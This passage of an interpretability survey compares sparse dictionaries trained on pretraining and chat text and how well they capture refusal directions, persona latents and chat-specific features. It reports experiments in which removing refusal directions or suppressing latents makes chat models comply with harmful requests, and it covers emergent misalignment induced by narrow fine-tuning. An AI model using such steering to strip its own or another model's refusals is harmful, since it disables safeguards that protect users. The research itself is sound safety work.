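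The researchers then tested all four dictionaries on the chat model's refusal direction. The dictionary trained on the base model's activations on chat text reconstructed the direction more accurately than the one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile. It also had a latent more closely aligned with the direction than any latent in the other dictionary.

A simple additive model makes the inference explicit. Let $t$ be the improvement from replacing the Pile with chat text and $m$ the improvement from replacing the base model with the chat model. If the two don't affect each other, then

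$$\text{score}(\text{base, chat text}) - \text{score}(\text{chat, Pile}) = t - m$$

The difference was positive, so the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. This result applies to these two texts and this pair of models. The ranking could easily reverse for a base and chat model that differ more from each other, such as the first-generation Gemma 2B pair.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that base models already refuse a substantial share of harmful requests and that refusal directions from chat models carry over to base models. If so, the base model has something like the refusal direction before post-training, and a dictionary could learn it from the base model's activations, given text in which it appears often enough.

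### Requests without replies

The researchers also trained a dictionary on LMSYS requests alone, without the replies. These requests came to only 100 million tokens, a quarter of the amount used to train the other dictionaries. The resulting dictionary still reconstructed the refusal direction better than the Pile dictionary did, and it beat the Pile dictionary on many of the other tests.

The chat dictionary's advantage can't depend on the assistant's replies, since training on requests alone was enough to beat the Pile dictionary. Replies were a possible explanation because the chat dictionary was trained on many of them and the Pile dictionary on none, as the Pile examples stopped where the reply would begin. It makes sense that replies aren't needed for a direction measured before the reply starts, but they may matter for behaviour that develops during a reply.

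The smaller token budget is less of a handicap than it appears, because requests alone contain more prompt endings per token than full conversations. If a request averaged 75 tokens and its reply 225 (invented figures), 100 million tokens of requests would contain about 1.3 million prompt endings, the same number as 400 million tokens of full conversations. Ghosh and colleagues also found that a single latent could identify a given concept about equally well in dictionaries trained on 5 million and 500 million web-text activations. The kind of text may therefore matter more than the amount once a dictionary has been trained on a moderate number of tokens, although the latents it learns continue to change with more data.

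Even with the shared template, some of the Pile dictionary's disadvantage could come from the length of its documents and be unrelated to harmful requests. If Pile documents averaged 1,000 tokens, 400 million tokens would contain only 400,000 prompt endings, and the Pile dictionary would have seen the relevant control tokens less than a third as often as the chat dictionary. However, the latent for the end of harmless prompts suggests that 400,000 endings were enough to learn common states. A cleaner test would cut Pile documents to the same lengths as the LMSYS requests and train a third dictionary on them.

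### Could chance explain the difference?

The researchers trained one dictionary per condition, and the result of training depends partly on a dictionary's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this dependence in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training dictionaries on the same activations in the same order and changing only the random seed. They paired each latent in one dictionary with exactly one in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

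By this standard, two dictionaries for one layer of Pythia 160M, each with about 32,000 latents, shared 42% of them. Dictionaries for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents each, shared only 30%. Paulo and Belrose also compared one Pythia dictionary with eight others and found that about 35% of its latents had no counterpart in any of them. Many of these unmatched latents had clear meanings, so a dictionary can lack an interpretable latent that another seed would have produced from the same text.

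This could in principle explain the 2024 result even if chat text had no effect. The chat run, but not the Pile run, may have produced a clean refusal latent by chance.

Several facts make that less likely. The experiment used ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty, which Paulo and Belrose found to be more consistent across seeds than TopK dictionaries. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, confirmed this on GPT-2 with many more runs. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. With 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 60, 81% of the latents in a ReLU dictionary were stable and 0.3% were unstable, compared with 52% and 10% for TopK.

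A refusal latent may be less reliable than these averages suggest. In the TopK dictionaries that Gerasimov and colleagues studied most closely, unstable latents were active less often than stable ones, on an average of 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. If 5% of requests were harmful and a refusal latent were active on 3 tokens of each harmful 300-token conversation, it would be active on 0.05% of all tokens, well below both figures. Longer training might not help, because the unstable share in these dictionaries levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion training tokens.

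Gerasimov and colleagues found that although individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, together they covered nearly the same part of the activation space in every run. A different seed could therefore divide refusal among different latents and still rebuild the whole direction about equally well. So among the 2024 results, the advantage in cosine similarity and relative error is more dependable than the finding that a single latent accounted for so much of the direction.

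The extra dictionaries also provide a partial check. Three dictionaries were trained on chat text: the main one, the one that used only requests and the one trained on the base model. All three rebuilt the refusal direction better than the chat-model dictionary trained on the Pile. If the text made no difference and the four were otherwise equal, the Pile dictionary would have come last by chance one time in four. The true figure should be lower, because the base-model dictionary was at a disadvantage. This calculation also ignores the size of the gap.

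More runs would settle the matter and take little compute, since the model is so small. The chance of every chat dictionary beating every Pile dictionary by luck would be 1 in 20 with three runs per text and 1 in 252 with five.

The researchers also used only one sparsity penalty and one type of dictionary. The resulting dictionaries differed in L0 (the number of active latents), so a sweep over the penalty would show whether the advantage holds at equal L0. It is also unknown whether it holds for TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries, which most of the newer suites use.

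### Several refusal directions

The test assumes that $r$ is the right target, but researchers have found since 2024 that refusal involves more than a single direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) identified several directions that influence refusal independently. They also found cones of directions, in which any positive combination of a few basic directions influences refusal.

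To study different reasons for declining, Joad and colleagues assembled 11 sets of prompts, covering dangerous requests, tasks beyond the model's abilities, questions with missing information and harmless requests that sound dangerous. They computed a direction for each set with the subtraction that Arditi and colleagues used. In the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly orthogonal. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest. Most of the sets shared a pool of harmless prompts, which may have made their directions look more alike than they are.

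The direction also depends on the method used to find it. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) studied how Qwen3 1.7B declines questions about facts it doesn't know. Kazei found one direction with a trained classifier, took another from a single dictionary latent, and optimised a third to make the model begin with a refusal. The angles between them ranged from 50° to 81° (cosine similarities from 0.64 down to 0.16), yet all three could make the model open its reply as if to refuse. The difference between averages was 63° from the classifier's direction. Kazei attributes this to the averages picking up the subject matter and dates of the questions along with the refusal.

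These findings weaken the assumption that a good dictionary should need only one latent for $r$. If $r$ combines recognising danger, preparing to decline and a difference in subject matter, a dictionary with a separate latent for each would be more informative than one with a single blended latent, but it would score worse in the regression at $k = 1$.

Kazei's results include a possible example. A Qwen-Scope dictionary trained on a base model and pretraining text represented these refusals with several latents, including ones for hedging, official language, apology and the opening word. A researcher can make sense of this list, but the dictionary explained only 50% of the variance at the end of the prompt.

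The existence of several refusal directions doesn't explain the Pile dictionary's poor result on the 2024 test, though. A compound target could require a few latents, but this dictionary needed more than 32, and the latents that contributed most had no clear link to harm or refusal. It may have had good latents for some other refusal direction. Repeating the test with the separate directions from Joad and colleagues would show which kinds of refusal each dictionary represents well.

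### Larger models

In the post, the researchers warned that their results might not generalise to much larger models, and nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment on one. They got the idea for the study when one of them noticed that the refusal direction was spread over many latents in a Gemma Scope dictionary for a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, but the post gives no measurements for that case.

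*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published comparison and uses the same model family. The researchers started with Gemma Scope dictionaries for the base version of Gemma 2 2B and trained them further on the chat version's activations on LMSYS-Chat-1M. The cosine similarity between the rebuilt and true refusal directions rose from 0.86 to 0.98.

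The small gap between these cosines corresponds to a large difference in error. If the rebuilt direction has cosine similarity $c$ to the true one and is rescaled to the best length, the relative squared error is $1 - c^2$, which is 26% for the original dictionary and 4% for the one with extra training. Removing most of the remaining error could be important to a researcher who wants to account for the whole direction, though Yeo and colleagues describe the improvement as slight.

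The comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of text than the 2024 experiment because the extra training introduced chat text, the chat model's activations and more tokens all at once. Any of these could have contributed to the result. Yeo and colleagues also did not report how many latents each dictionary needed, so the most striking part of the 2024 result remains untested on Gemma.

Later results on larger models may be more favourable to pretraining text. Joad and colleagues used Gemma Scope dictionaries for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and a public dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B. The Gemma dictionaries were trained in nearly the same way as the Pile dictionary in the 2024 test, with a chat model reading ordinary documents inside its template. Gemma 2 9B is about 18 times larger than the Qwen model, and its dictionaries were trained on at least ten times as many tokens. For each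 prompt, Joad and colleagues added up the contributions of selected refusal latents and compared the sum with the refusal direction for the prompt's category. The average cosine similarity ranged from 0.85 to 0.97 across the 11 categories. For their main set of safety refusals it was 0.92, which leaves an error of about 16% after rescaling.

Joad and colleagues report one average per category without naming the model, and they did not compare dictionaries trained on different kinds of text. Their test also starts from latents selected for being more active on refused requests, so it does not show how much unrelated latents contribute to the full reconstruction. If the averages come from Gemma, though, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that dictionaries trained on documents always miss refusal. More tokens, a larger model or a wider dictionary may make up for some of the missing chat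 text.

The 2024 researchers proposed testing the effect of dictionary width specifically. Gemma Scope includes base-model dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B with up to a million latents, and the same regression could show how many latents it takes to rebuild the refusal direction at each width. If the number fell from dozens to a few as width increased, researchers could study refusal with the widest existing dictionaries and skip the chat data. If it stayed high, the pretraining text would more likely contain too few examples of refusal for a dictionary of any practical width to capture the direction in a few latents.

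## Assistant features found with pretraining dictionaries

Rebuilding the refusal direction from a few latents is a demanding test. Many researchers need only a latent that is active during a certain assistant behaviour and changes that behaviour when turned up or down. Several teams have found such latents in dictionaries trained without chat text. But a comparison of a base model with its chat version, using both web and chat text, found latents that seem to exist only in the chat model.

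### Persona latents in GPT-4o

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* uses the widest dictionary of these studies, with 2.1 million latents from the base version of GPT-4o. The OpenAI researchers applied it to conversations with post-trained versions of the model to explain emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They trained the dictionary only on pretraining documents because they expected the representations behind this effect to form during pretraining.

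The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on eight sets of bad advice, on subjects from health to car maintenance, and on one set of insecure code. They then ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test questions and calculated how much the average activation of each latent had changed:

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_{\text{fine-tuned}}[f_i(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{original}}[f_i(x)]$$

They numbered the latents by their rank on this measure, averaged over the nine misaligned models. A large increase doesn't prove that a latent causes the misalignment, so they also added the directions of the top 1,000 latents to GPT-4o's activations, one at a time. They kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment and retested them at different strengths, allowing at most 10% of answers to be incoherent. Ten latents stood out because adding any of them made GPT-4o give misaligned answers and subtracting them reduced misalignment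 in the fine-tuned models.

The most effective was latent 10, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" latent. In web text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and in real conversations, on jailbreaks and passages users flagged as offensive. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.96 at distinguishing prompts that give the model a transgressive character from ordinary instructions, and 0.93 at distinguishing them from other kinds of jailbreak.

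Many of the other nine latents involve sarcasm. Latent 89, for example, responds to long passages of satirical bad advice on the web and to requests for sarcastic answers in conversations. Fiction, interviews and satire are common in pretraining text, so a dictionary can learn these characters without being trained on assistant conversations. Fine-tuning on bad advice then makes the chat model more likely to use them. In support of this account, adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o improved its predictions on every set of bad advice and worsened them on almost every set of good advice.

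The toxic persona latent became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, although the misalignment score on the behavioural test was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

The study compared a chat model with briefly fine-tuned copies of itself, so it did not test whether the dictionary has latents for what ordinary post-training adds, such as refusal. The researchers warn that longer and broader post-training might change a model's representations too much for this kind of dictionary.

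The researchers also knew which behaviour they were looking for. When they ranked latents on the fine-tuning examples instead of the test questions, the toxic persona latent and the three main sarcasm latents still ranked in the top 100, but two of the ten fell outside the top 1,000.

### Old latents, new triggers

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary post-training mostly changes when existing features are active and how strongly, much as the Gemma Scope team had speculated.

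The researchers trained dictionaries at three depths in each of six base models: Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. Each dictionary had 65,536 latents, with 100 active per token, and was trained on 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama. For comparison, they trained dictionaries on the chat models with 500 million tokens of LMSYS-Chat-1M.

This design separates the effect of changing the text from the effect of changing the model. Moving a base dictionary from SlimPajama to conversations raised its unexplained variance by about 5%, and moving it from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%. These figures are apparently percentage points. The base dictionaries left about 9% more variance unexplained than the chat dictionaries did, even though they were trained on four times as many tokens. The increase in unexplained variance was generally between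 5% and 10%, but much smaller for Qwen2.5, whose base models Galichin and colleagues believe had already been trained on many conversations.

They then looked for drift in individual latents. They ran both versions of each model on the same SlimPajama text and kept only the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which was 13% to 17% of tokens. On these, they computed two ratios:

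$$\text{ER} = \frac{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}_{\text{chat}} \rVert_2^2}{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - x_{\text{base}} \rVert_2^2}, \qquad \text{IR} = \frac{|A_{\text{base}} \cap A_{\text{chat}}|}{|A_{\text{base}} \cup A_{\text{chat}}|}$$

The explained ratio, ER, compares the dictionary's error on the chat activation with the distance between the two models' activations. The intersection ratio, IR, measures how much the sets of active latents, $A_{\text{base}}$ and $A_{\text{chat}}$, overlap. ER ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and IR from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 latents active in each model, this IR range means the two models shared between 18 and 67 active latents.

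Neither ratio is strong evidence for reuse of old concepts. If both activations have length 1 and their cosine is below 0.9, the squared distance between them is above 0.2, so any dictionary with a squared error of 0.1 would have an ER below 0.5, whatever had changed. One would also expect a low IR if the chat model had a new direction and the dictionary approximated it with the closest latents.

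Active latents can also change a great deal when the activations barely do, so a different set of active latents need not mean a large change in what the model represents. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 3 1B on 2,000 examples from a safety dataset. At layer 22, the activations before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of 0.980, but the latent activations had a similarity of only 0.707. The dictionary came from the same chat model, so this is not a test of pretraining text.

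In the refusal case study in *Feature Drift*, Galichin and colleagues used the dictionary for the middle of Gemma 2 2B to look for latents that were more active at the end of harmful requests than at the end of harmless ones. They did this separately for the base and chat models, and only 5 of the top 64 latents were the same for both.

The researchers then used the latents from each list to rebuild the chat model's refusal direction. With 64 latents, the rebuilt direction's cosine similarity to the true one was 0.51 for the chat model's list and 0.34 for the base model's. When they removed the direction rebuilt from the chat model's list, the share of safe answers to 100 harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%, much as it did when they removed the true direction. With the base model's list, it fell only to about 70%. When they added the rebuilt directions on harmless requests, the model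 refused about half the time with the chat model's list and less than 5% of the time with the base model's.

A dictionary trained only on SlimPajama therefore contains latents that can control refusal in a chat model. It is less certain that these latents drifted, because the researchers put the requests in Gemma's template for the chat model but used plain text for the base model. Some latents may have entered the chat model's list because of the template's control tokens. Using the same template for both models would have removed this ambiguity.

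The rebuilt direction also matches the true one poorly. Even with 64 latents, the cosine between them is 0.51, which leaves 74% of the squared length unexplained. This may be partly because the method allowed only latents that were more active on harmful requests and gave them only positive weights. In the earlier Qwen experiment, one of the three most important latents in each dictionary was more active on harmless requests.

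### Refusal latents in public dictionaries

Two 2025 studies used Gemma Scope's public base-model dictionaries to look for the causes of refusal in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B.

In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) asked what makes the model produce the refusal direction. They measured the refusal direction at layer 15 and calculated which changes at layer 5 would increase it most. Then they ranked the layer-5 latents by how closely their directions matched those changes. The latent numbers they list are all below 16,384, so they probably used the narrowest Gemma Scope dictionary.

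The researchers wrote three harmless requests that were close to what the model would refuse: one about hugging, one about a laboratory experiment with a new bacterium and one about getting paid by a client. The top latents included ones for sexual content on the first request, infectious disease on the second and scams on the third. The model normally answered all three, but when the researchers added one of these latents while it read the request, it refused and gave a matching reason. With the scam latent active, for example, it declined to explain how to defraud people.

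These latents are for subjects that the model treats as dangerous, all of which appear on web pages. The study didn't look for a latent for refusal itself, and its evidence comes from only three handwritten requests and one arbitrarily chosen layer.

Yeo and colleagues looked for both kinds of latent. Besides Gemma, they studied the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, using the narrower Llama Scope dictionaries of 32,768 latents. They took the ten latents in each layer most closely aligned with the refusal direction, pooled them, and kept the 20 with the largest estimated effect on whether the reply opened with a refusal. Turning these 20 down made both models comply with harmful requests, and turning them up caused refusals of harmless ones.

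Turning down the 20 latents had little effect on unrelated abilities. Gemma's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 62.2% to 60.1%. When Yeo and colleagues instead turned down the latents whose activation differed most between harmful and harmless requests, accuracy fell to 23.2%, because many of those latents had nothing to do with refusal. Ranking latents by activation alone can therefore be misleading in a base dictionary. The OpenAI team avoided this problem by testing each candidate's effects.

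Yeo and colleagues tried to separate harm from refusal by repeating the search for each of seven categories of harmful request. Seven latents in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category. Turning down these shared latents weakened refusal more than turning down the latents specific to a category, even for requests in that category. Turning down the specific latents also cut the activity of the shared ones by about half, while turning down a much larger random set cut it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. Latents for particular harms seem to promote refusal by helping to activate a more general group.

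One of the shared latents in Llama is described as responding to phrases about safety and expertise in using products, and another to words about whether something is safe or suitable. The web passages that activate them most include warnings to proceed with caution and advice to leave a task to a trained professional. These concepts come from product labels and legal notices, and the chat model apparently uses them when it refuses a request.

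The shared latents were also useful for detecting harmful requests. Yeo and colleagues trained one classifier on the shared latents and another on the full activations, using openly harmful and harmless requests. They then tested both on disguised harmful requests that had fooled the chat model. For Gemma, the classifier trained on the seven shared latents scored 0.85, and the one trained on full activations scored 0.52. For Llama, the scores were 0.66 and 0.03.

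Even so, the latents are only loosely aligned with the refusal direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.23 for the shared ones and 0.19 for the others. Yeo and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the latents have no obvious connection with refusal. They recommend training more dictionaries on chat models.

### Latents found only in the chat model

Dictionaries trained on a base model can't show whether the chat model has directions that the base model lacks. A crosscoder can, at least in principle. It is a dictionary shared by two models, in which each latent has one activation value but a separate direction for each model:

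$$\hat{x}^{\text{base}} = b^{\text{base}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{chat}} = b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\text{chat}}$$

The encoder computes $f_i$ from both models' activations on the same token. If a latent helps reconstruct only the chat model's activations, training should shrink its base direction towards zero.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents. The training data was 100 million tokens of web pages from FineWeb and 100 million tokens of conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which compares models from different families, also uses an equal mix of these two collections.

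Minder and colleagues counted a latent as chat-only if its base direction was no more than a fifth as long as its chat direction. A crosscoder with the usual L1 penalty had 3,176 such latents, which would suggest that post-training adds a great deal. But most of them turned out to be artefacts of the penalty, which is

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i \left( \lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert_2 + \lVert d_i^{\text{chat}} \rVert_2 \right)$$

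One artefact is complete shrinkage. If a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model, the penalty can push its base direction to zero, which leaves the concept in the base model's reconstruction error.

The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder uses two latents for a concept that both models share. Suppose a shared latent has an activation of 1 and a direction of length 1 in each model. Its penalty is $2\lambda$. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent that are always active together reconstruct the same activations, with a total penalty of $\lambda + \lambda = 2\lambda$. The loss is the same either way, so a concept that the base model already has can appear to be specific to the chat model.

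To detect these cases, Minder and colleagues measured how much of each chat-only latent was present in the base model's reconstruction and in its error. They also trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK, which directly limits the average number of active latents. Two latents use twice as much of this limit as one, so splitting a shared concept between them is now penalized.

| Latents | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
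|---|---|---|
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Most of the 134 remaining chat-only latents passed the checks for both artefacts. They make up less than 0.2% of the dictionary, but the true number of chat-specific latents may be higher. BatchTopK favours shared latents, because a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model ranks ahead of one that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. The cut-off for direction length also excludes some latents that pass the other checks.

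Classifying latents by the length of their directions remains generally unreliable. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) notes that many latents flagged this way represent shared concepts. Crosscoders that reserve some latents for one model from the start have the same problem.

The latents that survived in Gemma mostly have clear meanings. One is active on requests for harmful instructions, and another on requests based on stereotypes. Others respond when a user states something false, leaves out necessary information, specifies the length of the answer, or asks about the model's own feelings. About 40% are active mainly on control tokens.

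The chat-specific latents also affect what the model writes. Minder and colleagues ran the chat model's later layers on the base model's activations, which made its predictions much worse. They ranked the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the largest differences in direction length and added the top half to those activations. This closed half of the gap in predictions near the start of the reply, while adding the bottom half closed only 6%. Over whole replies, though, slightly more of the difference between the two models was in the crosscoder's reconstruction error than in its latents, so the latents missed much of that difference even with 50% chat text in training.

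Minder and colleagues can't tell whether post-training created the directions these latents represent or made existing directions active in new situations. Both probably happen. In the L1 crosscoder, they found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with nearly the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were active mostly in different contexts, which fits the second explanation. But in the BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-only latent had a cosine similarity above 0.9 to any shared or base-only latent. A base dictionary may therefore have no single latent that closely matches any of them.

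### Why the results differ

The studies of Gemma 2 2B are easiest to compare because they used the same model. Dictionaries trained without chat text had latents that could cause or prevent refusal, while the crosscoder had chat-only latents for particular kinds of request that the model declines. In the earlier experiment on a small Qwen model, a dictionary trained on the Pile needed dozens of latents to represent refusal. Possible explanations for the difference are wider dictionaries, concepts that are already common in pretraining text, and an easier test.

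| Study | Chat text in dictionary training | Width | Concepts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* | None added | 2.1 million | Toxic and sarcastic characters |
| Galichin and colleagues | None added | 65,536 | 64 latents that together control refusal |
| Lee and colleagues | None added | Probably about 16,000 | Dangerous subjects |
| Yeo and colleagues, Llama | None added | 32,768 | Caution, suitability, particular harms |
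| Minder and colleagues | 50% | 73,728 | Types of refused request, false statements, questions about the model |

Width explains little of this. The Llama dictionaries had useful latents at exactly the same width as the Qwen one, and so did the dictionary in the study by Lee and colleagues, which was probably half as wide. Extra width also didn't produce a compact refusal direction. Galichin and colleagues trained a dictionary twice as wide as the Qwen one on five times as many tokens, but 64 of its latents still left most of the direction unexplained. A dictionary with millions of latents might do better. The OpenAI study doesn't settle this, because it didn't test whether latents could reconstruct the refusal direction.

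How often a concept appears in pretraining text explains more. Researchers using pretraining dictionaries found features for villains, satire, scams, diseases and safety warnings, all of which are common on the web. The crosscoder's chat-only latents respond to things that are rare in ordinary documents, such as control tokens and questions about the model itself. In the earlier formula, $q_i^{\text{pre}}$ is high for the first group and low for the second. The Pile dictionary for Qwen also fits this pattern, since it had a latent for mentions of harm but none for the end of a harmful request.

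Frequency in the text can't fully explain the crosscoder result, because that study also added the chat model's activations. A latent missing from the base model would be missing from a dictionary trained on that model's activations, even if the text were all conversations. Researchers could test how many of the 134 latents depend on the text by training a dictionary on Gemma's chat version with web text alone and checking which of those latents it contains.

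The difference between the tests probably matters just as much, because a latent can be useful for changing a behaviour without representing it well. If a latent has a cosine similarity of $c$ to the refusal direction, adding $1/c$ units of it moves the activation one unit along that direction. At the average similarity of 0.23 that Yeo and colleagues report, this takes about 4.3 units. The latent would score badly in a reconstruction test, since it captures only $0.23^2 \approx 5\%$ of the direction's squared length. It could still cause a refusal, although about 95% of the added vector's squared length would lie in other directions, which might make the answer less coherent.

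Researchers who want to change a behaviour can also choose the best few latents from thousands or millions, and it doesn't matter if the rest of the behaviour is spread across the dictionary. This is much easier than reconstructing the whole refusal direction from a few latents. Galichin and colleagues found that the same 64 latents gave strong control over refusal but reconstructed its direction poorly.

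Pretraining dictionaries are therefore more reliable for finding some latents related to a behaviour than for showing that a latent doesn't exist. Kazei found refusal latents in the Qwen-Scope dictionary mentioned earlier, though only the one for the opening word had a causal effect. But a search of all 32,768 latents found none that marked the model's confident wrong answers, only latents for topics, phrasing and formatting. The model may have no common internal state for making things up, or it may have one that the dictionary never learned.

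## Fine-tuning a pretraining dictionary on chat data

A researcher who suspects that a dictionary lacks an assistant state can continue training it on chat data instead of training a new one from scratch. This takes little compute and produces latents that are better at detecting harmful requests. But in the most thorough test, fine-tuning closed only about half the gap between the original dictionary and a simple classifier that doesn't use a dictionary. Researchers have measured how much fine-tuning worsens a dictionary's performance on ordinary documents, but not when the fine-tuning data consists of conversations.

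### The procedure

Fine-tuning minimises the same loss as the original training, from a different starting point and on different activations:

1. Load the dictionary's matrices, offsets and any thresholds. Score it on held-out conversations and held-out pretraining text.
2. Run conversations through the chat model in its template, preferably with replies that the model wrote itself, and record the activations at the dictionary's layer.
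3. Restart the learning rate. Developers often lower it towards zero by the end of training, so it has to rise again before the dictionary can change much.
4. Hold the sparsity penalty at its old value, or adjust it to reach a chosen L0.
5. Continue training on shuffled activations from many conversations.
6. Repeat the scores on both kinds of text, and look for particular assistant latents.

The scale of the activations is easy to get wrong. McDougall and colleagues divide activations by a constant $c$ during training, so that their average squared length is 1, and then rescale the finished dictionary to work on raw activations. If a developer fine-tunes the released dictionary on raw activations, every squared error is $c^2$ times as large as in the original training, so the old value of $\lambda$ has only $1/c^2$ of its former weight. The developer has to undo the rescaling or choose a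 new $\lambda$.

A fixed penalty doesn't guarantee a fixed L0. The base dictionary for Mistral 7B had an L0 of 95 when the base model processed the Pile, but 190 on the chat model's replies. If L0 changes during fine-tuning, part of any change in reconstruction comes from using more or fewer latents. TopK dictionaries avoid this problem.

### What changes and what can be lost

The mildest change fine-tuning can make to a latent is to adjust its activation threshold. A latent for safety warnings might stay inactive at the end of a dangerous request because the signal there falls just below the threshold, and lowering the threshold would let it activate without changing its meaning. Fine-tuning can also rotate a latent's direction towards the chat model's version of a concept. If it rotates far enough, the latent represents something else and the dictionary loses the old concept.

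Not every latent is equally exposed to this. For a single activation, the gradient of the squared error with respect to latent $i$'s direction is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial d_i}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 = -2\, f_i(x)\,(x - \hat{x})$$

which is zero whenever the latent is inactive. A latent that never activates in conversation, such as one for stylesheet links, therefore keeps its direction. It also takes up space that an assistant state could have used. Without some extra mechanism, a new assistant state has to take over a latent that is already active in conversation, and pretraining text may need that latent too. The decoder's constant offset also affects every reconstruction, so a change to it can make web pages worse even where the latents are intact.

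One safeguard is to replay some of the original data. If a share $r$ of the fine-tuning tokens comes from pretraining text, a direction found only in that text contributes to the loss at a fraction $r$ of its former frequency. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026), which adapts dictionaries for image models, draws 20% of its samples from the original data. It also freezes the encoder and trains only the decoder, so every latent has the same activation as before on a given input. This can improve what a latent adds to the reconstruction, but it can't create a detector for a new state.

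### Five million tokens for Mistral 7B

The July 2024 study that tested Mistral dictionaries across models also fine-tuned the base model's dictionary on 5 million activations from the chat model. The learning rate rose to its original peak over the first 5% of the run and fell to zero over the last 20%. The L1 penalty stayed at its original value from the first step. This was the researchers' first attempt, and they did not tune the settings.

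The fine-tuning run also used a batch size of 256 activations instead of 4,096. Training a dictionary from scratch on 800 million tokens took about 195,000 updates. Fine-tuning used 160 times less data but, because of the smaller batches, still made about 19,500 updates, a tenth as many.

The researchers did the same for Qwen1.5 0.5B with 2.5 million activations. The table gives scores for the chat models on text from the Pile. Unlike the transfer tests described earlier, these scores include the unusually large activations.

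| Chat model | Dictionary | L0 | Loss increase | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Base, unchanged | 170 | 0.14 | 32.2% |
| Mistral 7B | Base, fine-tuned | 86 | 0.11 | 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Chat, from scratch | 101 | 0.08 | 69.4% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | Base, unchanged | 46 | 0.70 | −160.2% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | Base, fine-tuned | 28 | 0.39 | 74.2% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | Chat, from scratch | 28 | 0.43 | 76.2% |

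Fine-tuning brought both dictionaries close to the ones trained from scratch, but much of the gain came from the large activations, which make up less than 1% of all activations. With these excluded, the Mistral dictionary already explained 60.9% of the variance before fine-tuning and raised the loss by only 0.10. On ordinary activations, fine-tuning probably added about 4 or 5 percentage points of explained variance and cut the number of active latents by a third, without clearly improving the loss.

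For Qwen, the unchanged dictionary raised the loss by 0.24 on ordinary activations, less than either of the other dictionaries in the table. Fine-tuning seems to have made it more like the dictionary trained from scratch, which explains more variance but preserves predictions less well.

All of the fine-tuning text came from the Pile. The study uses "chat activations" to mean activations from a chat model, so the experiment adapted a dictionary to a new model, not to conversational text. The hypothetical assistant state described earlier would occur on average 0.5 times in 5 million Pile tokens and 2,500 times in 5 million chat tokens. The researchers described fine-tuning on the chat model's own replies as a natural next step. They didn't check whether the fine-tuned latents were as interpretable as those trained from scratch.

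*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* gives a reason for that check. It fine-tuned dictionaries after their language models had changed through training on synthetic text, which closed most of the reconstruction gap. Classifiers that used all of a dictionary's latents did not get worse, but classifiers limited to the top few latents stayed worse than before. The information was still in the dictionary but spread over more latents, much like refusal in the Pile dictionary for Qwen.

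### Choosing the fine-tuning text

*Decoding Dark Matter* shows that the choice of fine-tuning text can affect which words a dictionary has latents for, although its main example is physics. The researchers started with a dictionary for the first Gemma 2B that had 16,384 latents and was trained on OpenWebText. They used 9,200 tokens from physics papers to find similar passages in OpenWebText, then fine-tuned the dictionary for 1,000 steps on 13.9 million tokens of those passages. As a control, they fine-tuned the same dictionary on ordinary OpenWebText. At an L0 of 100, the physics version had latents for a much larger share of the rare words in physics papers. The control separates the effect of the text from that of extra training, which the fine-tuning experiment by Yeo and colleagues could not do.

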